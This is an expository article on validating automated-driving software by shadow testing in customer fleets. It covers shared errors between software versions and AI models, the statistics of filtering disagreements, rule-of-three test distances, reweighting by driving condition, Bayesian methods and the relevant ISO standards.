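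Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and 121 of these pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

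Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

### Shared errors in learned models

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors between object detectors on images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which belong to the same family of designs, were both wrong in 14.5% of cases, compared with 7.8% for YOLOv8n and the differently designed FCOS. A candidate detector often resembles its predecessor, so engineers would probably find more of its mistakes by comparing it with a different design. Even five different designs were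 all wrong in 4.4% of cases, which no voting scheme can correct.

A tester who compares only detections would miss most errors that arise later in the software. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated collisions of two driving systems, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive. Each system had detected the other road user before about 96% of its collisions. The scenes were deliberately dangerous, so the share may differ in ordinary traffic.

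Language models also share errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Taking the majority result of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of questions and 60% in another. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

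If driving networks behave similarly, comparing versions will become less informative as they improve, because each version will make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them with its predecessor.

### Three dangerous errors among 30,000 disagreements

Suppose a fleet drives 3 million km a day and the shadow copies disagree with the live drivers once every 100 km. That makes 30,000 disagreements a day. Suppose three of them are dangerous errors by the shadow copy, and an automatic filter catches 90% of such errors while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The expected number of reports is

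$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 29{,}997 \approx 2.7 + 300 \approx 303.$$

The filter has removed 99% of the disagreements, but fewer than 1% of the remaining reports show a dangerous error, so a reviewer has to open 112 of them, on average, to find one. This number would hardly change if the filter caught all three errors instead of an average of 90%. For half the reports to show dangerous errors, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless disagreements.

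Engineers can raise the *criticality threshold* so that only more dangerous situations produce a report. If this cut false alarms to 60 a day and reported real errors to 1.8, one report in 34 would be real, but the filter would miss almost one more dangerous error a day. It would also discard serious mistakes that happened to be harmless at the time. For example, a candidate that ignores a red light at an empty junction has no time-to-collision value, because there is nothing to hit.

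*Ranking* puts the most dangerous or unusual reports first. If reviewers can handle 50 of the day's 300 reports, a random order would show them an average of 0.45 real errors, while a good ranking could show them most of the 2.7 in the full set. In practice, reports below fiftieth place are never reviewed, because another 300 arrive the next day. A ranking that favours unusual cases can also place a new fault too low to be reviewed if its disagreements resemble those of a known one.

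*Human review* lets testers consider context, such as a driver slowing down because a pedestrian waved. At ten minutes each, 303 reports take about 50 hours, or a day's work for six or seven people. Reviewers discard errors they can't recognise from the recording, and they have to guess what would have happened after the point where the shadow copy would have driven differently. If they recognise 90% of the real errors and misjudge 2% of the false alarms, they pass on about 2.4 real errors and 6 false alarms.

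Teams can't easily measure how many dangerous errors the filter discards. In this example, it discards about 29,700 disagreements a day, of which 0.3 on average are dangerous errors. A team that checked 1,000 of these disagreements at random every day would find a dangerous one about every 100 days. Engineers can instead run a candidate with known faults and count how many the filter flags, but this tests the filter only on the kinds of fault they thought of.

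### When both systems are wrong and agree

If both systems make the same mistake, the tester has no disagreement to filter, rank or review. This *silent failure* looks the same as good driving in the log.

Shared inputs can cause silent failures even when the two versions have different designs. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that frozen images, delays and bad calibration can corrupt a vehicle's data in ways that extra sensors don't correct. If a camera image freezes for 0.4 seconds at 25 m/s, both versions end up planning from an image taken 10 metres back. A separate check that the image changes while the wheels turn would catch this.

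Shared definitions are another cause. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a program that compared two satellite catalogues and counted the objects that one listed as still in orbit and the other did not. The program made each count twice, using different programming languages and data formats, and got 932 both times. The correct number was about 220.

Both methods had imported the same list of status codes and treated every code missing from it as "still in orbit", including the code for a spacecraft that had docked with another. One catalogue's record of Gemini 8 ended when it docked, while the other recorded its landing, so the program wrongly counted a contradiction. Rovai then asked language models to write independent checks of this count, and 72 of 75 repeated the error.

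Two versions of driving software could share a failure if both learned from images in which nobody had labelled people on electric scooters. Models from different developers can share assumptions too. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions. On inspection, four of the six were genuine shared errors, including one in which all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

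Scoring rules can also hide a shared failure. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) examines NAVSIM, the benchmark based on recorded driving, which does not penalize some failures if the reference also fails. In those cases, a "blind" test planner ranked highest, although its paths matched the recorded driving poorly.

Engineers can review a random sample of the moments when both systems agreed, but the fleet drives 3 million km a day, or 60,000 hours at an average of 50 km/h, so watching 1% would take 600 hours. A quicker check uses later data from the same drive. If both systems first detect a cyclist at 15 metres, the late detection can act as a trigger even though they agreed throughout. This doesn't help if neither ever detects the cyclist.

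## How much safety can shadow driving prove?

Fatal accidents are so rare that a small test fleet can drive for years without one, even if its software is no safer than a human driver. Customers' cars cover far more ground, which is why Koenig and colleagues wanted to run automated functions in the background while customers drive. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 km a day, they cover 3 million km a day. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would take a month to cover the same distance.

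### The rule of three

Suppose failures occur independently of each other, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The probability of driving $n$ km without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The higher the rate, the luckier the engineers must have been to see no failures. To find the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%, they solve

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

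Under the *rule of three*, $n$ km without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about $3/n$ per km. Engineers therefore need 300 million km without a failure to show that failures occur less than once every 100 million km. The customer fleet drives that far in 100 days, while the hundred test cars would need more than eight years.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the tested car is 95% likely to be safe.

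Good cars can also fail this test. A car that averages one failure per 100 million km has a 5% chance of completing 300 million km without a failure, and even a car ten times as safe has only a 74% chance. Engineers can allow for one failure if they decide to beforehand, but the required distance then rises to 474 million km.

A large fleet also makes it tempting to repeat a failed test. Suppose a candidate version fails once every 100 million km, and after each failure the engineers restart the count without changing the software. The chance of at least one clean run rises from 5% in one attempt to 40% in ten, which would take the customer fleet less than a year. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns against extending a failed test for this reason.

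Their paper analyses ISO 21448, the international standard on dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. An example in the standard uses the same formula with a confidence of 67%, which requires a failure-free distance of only 1.1 times the target interval between failures, instead of 3 times. At 99% the factor is 4.6. The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level, so two companies can both meet their targets after driving very different distances.

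### Published estimates of the distance

The best-known estimates come from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They used American accident rates for 2013 and a 95% confidence level.

| Event and human rate per 100 million miles | What the test has to show | Miles required |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1.09 | No higher rate, if none occur | 275 million |
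| Deaths, 1.09 | A rate 20% lower | 11 billion |
| Deaths, 1.09 | A rate 5% lower | 215 billion |
| Reported injuries, 77 | No higher rate, if none occur | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes, 190 | No higher rate, if none occur | 1.6 million |

The two figures for a lower death rate also assume that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The required distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks, because it takes more deaths to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles (about 18 billion km).

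An often-quoted estimate of the test distance needed on German motorways is 6.6 billion km. It is based on a rate of one fatal accident per 662 million km and the assumption that the automated car is twice as safe as human drivers. Over 6.6 billion km, human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents and the automated car about five. That difference is just large enough to give the car roughly an even chance of passing at 95% confidence. Requiring an 80% chance, as in the American calculation, would lengthen the test.

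*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses a much stricter target. It estimates that a car would have to drive 30 billion miles to show that it is a thousand times as safe as a person. That is the average distance between fatal accidents at the target rate, so driving that far without a fatal accident would support the target with only 63% confidence. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 90 billion miles.

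*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters little for the 11 billion miles, in which Kalra and Paddock's improved cars would have about 99 fatalities, but it matters more for a car that is 90% safer, because a test could end after only a few fatalities.

Kalra and Paddock also estimate that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure the death rate to within 20%. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, questions why they assume only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, the time falls to 14 years. To drive the 11 billion miles, the fleet that covers 3 million km a day would need nearly 17 years, and a million cars driven as in the post would need less than two. Large manufacturers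 can therefore reach these distances, if shadow kilometres count in the same way as kilometres with the automation in control.

### What a shadow kilometre counts

They don't, because a shadow copy can't have an accident. Engineers have to count the dangerous errors they find in its logs and recordings instead. If they detect a share $q$ of all failures, they see failures at a rate of $q\lambda$, and a clean record supports only

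$$\lambda < \frac{3}{qn}.$$

If a filter catches 90% of dangerous errors and reviewers recognise 90% of the errors it catches, $q$ is 0.81, and the required distance rises from 300 million km to 370 million km. That is a modest increase for a large fleet, but engineers can't calculate it without knowing $q$. For silent failures, which the candidate shares with the live system, $q$ may be close to zero.

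For some failures $q$ is exactly zero, so no distance is long enough. For example, a car driving itself on the motorway may ask a person who has been reading to take over before a construction site, and that person may need eight seconds or grab the wheel too hard. In a silent test with a human driver, the person is already driving, so neither problem can occur. Accidents that arise from other drivers' reactions to the car can't occur either, since nobody reacts to a shadow copy.

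The real driver also determines which situations the shadow copy encounters. If the driver slows to 30 km/h beside a row of parked cars, the copy never has to react to a child running out while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, even if the copy would have driven that fast. A clean record is therefore evidence about the copy's errors in situations that other drivers created. The copy's own driving could lead to more dangerous situations or safer ones.

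The inference works better for functions that rarely act, such as automatic emergency braking. On most journeys the system does nothing, so it doesn't influence where the car goes. ISO 21448 uses emergency braking to show how to set a target. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example requires that the system brake without cause no more often than people cause rear-end collisions. A silent test can count these needless braking commands directly.

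Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how to judge such a command. If a safety monitor actually stops the car and no accident follows, that doesn't show that stopping was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on their model. But if the decision didn't change what happened next, they can judge it from the later recordings. This is the case in a silent test whenever the driver carries on normally. For example, if the copy called for braking at an overhead sign and the car passed under it unharmed, the command was wrong.

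The standard also allows a less strict target for needless braking, because only some needless braking causes a collision. Suppose one rear-end collision per 2 million km is acceptable. If another car is close behind in one of ten cases, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of five of those, then one needless braking in 50 causes a collision. The system may therefore brake needlessly once every 40,000 km, and the clean distance required falls from 6 million km to 120,000 km. The silent test can measure how often the copy brakes and how close the following car is, but not how often the following driver would fail to react in time, so that figure has to come from another source.

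The amount of detail in the log also matters. Salako and Muhammad use an example with 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, of which two were needless interventions and two were missed dangers. A coarser log might record only that there were four failures. They show mathematically that conclusions drawn from such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even if an engineer makes pessimistic assumptions about what is missing. The problem is extreme for a fleet that reports only the number of disagreements per kilometre, because most disagreements aren't failures.

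### Where customers drive

Customers don't drive on a representative sample of roads. Someone who commutes 15 km each way on the same road drives 3,000 km in 100 days but sees only 15 km of road. If 100,000 people do this, they drive 300 million km on at most 1.5 million km of distinct road. A fault that depends on the shape of a particular junction either appears every day or never, so the repeated trips are far from independent. Salako and Muhammad also consider independence between successive decisions an approximation at best.

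Weather and region cause a similar bias. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, the statistician Feng Guo discusses selection bias in early deployments of automated cars, which companies place in safer surroundings. Silent testing with human drivers avoids that bias because customers can drive anywhere. But if most buyers of a model live in warm cities, the fleet will still rarely drive in snow.

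Reweighting is the usual reply. Engineers divide driving into conditions and give each the weight it will have in later use. Let $w_i$ be the share of condition $i$ in that later use and $n_i$ the clean kilometres the fleet has driven in it. The combined failure rate is $\sum w_i \lambda_i$, and a clean record supports, at 95% confidence, $\sum n_i \lambda_i < 3$. In the worst case, all the failures occur in the condition with the least evidence relative to its weight, so

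$$\sum_i w_i \lambda_i < 3 \max_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}.$$

If the fleet drives in each condition exactly as often as later users will, this is the ordinary rule of three. Now suppose snow makes up 2% of later use but only 0.2% of the fleet's driving. Of 300 million clean kilometres, 600,000 were in snow, and the bound is

$$3 \times \frac{0.02}{600{,}000} = 10^{-7},$$

or one failure per 10 million km, ten times weaker than the total distance suggests. To restore the original bound, the fleet needs 6 million km in snow, which takes 1,000 days instead of 100. Reweighting gives an honest result but can't replace the missing kilometres. The developer could also restrict the function to dry roads, which removes snow from the claim.

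Testers can choose difficult routes and correct for this afterwards. In *importance sampling*, they make rare conditions more common in the test and give results from those conditions a correspondingly lower weight. Betschinske and colleagues found simulation studies that used this method, but no road-test study that used it to calculate a shorter test distance. A route has so many properties, from bends to traffic and weather, that it is hard to determine how much more common each combination has become. Customers also choose their own routes, so the developer can select which trips to analyse but not where people drive.

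### When the software changes

Suppose the developer tests a new candidate every four weeks. In that time the fleet drives 84 million km, enough to show, at best, a failure rate below one per 28 million km. If the distance count restarts with each candidate, it never reaches the 300 million km.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test results support a reliability claim only for the version that produced them. For components that learn from data, it says that reusing results from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what has changed. Betschinske and colleagues also warn that small software changes can alter behaviour considerably.

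Statisticians have tried to reuse some of the evidence from earlier versions. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that treats safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change is an improvement. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, which may be wrong because a new version can also contain regressions.

Silent testing can help check whether a new version makes fewer dangerous errors than the old one. While a person drives, the car can run both versions as shadow copies on the same inputs. Suppose this reveals 20 dangerous errors that only one version made, 4 by the new version and 16 by the old. If each version were equally likely to make each of these errors, the new version would do at least this well only 0.6% of the time. At one such error per million kilometres, the fleet would collect 20 in a week by driving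 20 million kilometres. Showing that the new version makes fewer detectable errors than the old one takes far less driving than showing that either is safe. The comparison leaves out errors that both versions make, and it doesn't show whether the new version's 4 errors are worse than the old version's 16.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets engineers take into account what they already believe about a version. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires them to specify, before the test, how likely they consider each possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can do credibly. In the conservative form, they state only a partial belief, and the method uses the least favourable assumptions for the rest.

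Suppose engineers have a confidence $a$, before the test, that a version is free of the faults in question. In the least favourable case, it otherwise fails at a rate just above the limit $p$. After $n$ clean kilometres, their confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is

$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,e^{-pn}}.$$

For a limit of one failure per 100 million km and a final confidence of 95%, the required distance depends strongly on where they start:

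| Confidence before the test | Clean distance required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 514 million km |
| 50% | 294 million km |
| 80% | 156 million km |
| 90% | 75 million km |

If the engineers assume beforehand a 90% chance that the software has no faults, a single four-week test is enough. But they have to justify the 90%, and it is hard to believe that software that has to understand city traffic is free of faults. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning experience with earlier systems into such a number. Until one exists, they recommend starting from an assumption that favours no particular failure rate, which leads back to the rule of three.

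### Looking for unknown situations

Developers can also use a fleet to find situations they hadn't thought of. Bias is less of a problem here, because a single recording of a new kind of accident black spot is useful regardless of why the car was there. If a situation arises once every 10 million km, the customer fleet encounters it about every three days, and the hundred test cars about every 104 days.

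*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a survey of ways to find test scenarios for city driving, discusses silent testing in this role. It credits Wachenfeld and Winner with first proposing the design that Wang later developed. The design's filter flags some harmless behaviour as dangerous even when perception is correct, and people have to remove those cases by hand.

Engineers can estimate what share of future cases will be of a type they haven't seen. A standard method, Good-Turing estimation, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If reviewers have sorted 2,000 confirmed cases into types and 40 types have occurred only once, about 2% of further cases will be of a new type. The estimate covers only situations that set off a trigger.

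The developer can then test each situation many times in simulation. If situation $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per kilometre and the candidate fails in a fraction $p_i$ of cases, the total failure rate is $\sum f_i p_i$. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 50,000 km, and the candidate handles all 30,000 simulated variations. By the rule of three, it fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, so this situation causes fewer than one failure per 500 million km. To show this by driving alone, the fleet would need to drive 1.5 billion km.

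The saving depends on the simulated drivers reacting like real ones and on $f_i$ staying the same when the candidate takes control. Betschinske and colleagues report an objection by Putze and colleagues that a continuously driving system influences the situations it gets into. For instance, a cautious candidate that leaves long gaps will have more cars cut in ahead of it than the human drivers did when the fleet measured the frequency.

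The theory behind such combinations is also new. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) found that most statistical work on automated cars concerns distance driven, although the industry increasingly relies on scenarios. It offers a first model for calculating how much scenario tests reduce operational risk. Guo's team at Virginia Tech studied how to choose the scenarios. They drew about 300,000 short segments, covering some 31,000 miles, from a database of 33 million miles of ordinary human driving, and weighted dangerous moments differently from everyday ones. They then selected a small set of these as test cases for comparing automated systems with human drivers. A shadow fleet could add newer and rarer situations to such a database.

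Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including scenario tests, simulation and Bayesian statistics. They concluded that each had gaps or other serious weaknesses and that none could fully replace road tests. The ratings are their own judgment, and the automotive supplier Continental funded the work. But a supplier would gain from a cheaper method, so the negative result is credible.

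### Standards and fleet mileage

ISO 21448 divides the evidence for safety into known and unknown scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues list long-term fleet tests and exploration in real traffic among the methods the standard recommends for unknown scenarios. Silent testing can contribute to both methods, but the distance driven counts as meeting the target only if the developer can also argue that the tests sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios. The standard also requires a process for monitoring the system after release, which includes checking whether the risk estimated at release was accurate. The live system's behaviour matters most for that check because its decisions have observable consequences.

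ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on automated driving, lists five main challenges for testing. Silent testing helps with four of them. It is well suited to finding unknown scenarios, and it runs in customers' cars, which come in many of the configurations that developers have to validate. It can also expose errors in learned components and adds some evidence to the statistical case for safety. It contributes almost nothing to the fifth challenge, safety when the system and the driver hand control to each other. Wang treats silent testing as one of a family of validation methods, with a role that depends on how much it covers and where it can be applied. *Verification and validation* lists finding unknown dangerous scenarios and proving safety statistically as the two keys to validation. Silent testing is much better at finding those scenarios than at providing statistical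 proof.

The technical report also has sections on preventing regressions and on continuous monitoring in the field. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly recommends continuous testing and testing after acceptance, though it doesn't apply to commercial cars.

Standards bodies may not expect billions of test kilometres. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of another ISO document, TS 5083, suggests that systems which drive themselves under certain conditions need about as much real-world test driving as current assistance systems that a person supervises. The usual calculation would require far more for the more automated systems. Developers who follow the draft would therefore have to prove most of a system's safety by means other than distance driven.

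In its letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, as quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla also wrote that it could draw on "billions of miles of real-world driving data" from customers' cars. The number is plausible, since 200,000 cars each driving 30 km (19 miles) a day cover about 1.4 billion miles a year. Tesla argued that this data let it develop its system more efficiently than a few automated cars in a few places would.

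That is a reasonable claim about development, because data from a billion miles of human driving can help engineers improve their software even if no candidate version ever ran during most of those miles. But the quoted passages don't support a failure rate. For that, Tesla would have had to state how many of the miles each software version had processed, under which conditions, what it counted as a failure and how many failures it found.
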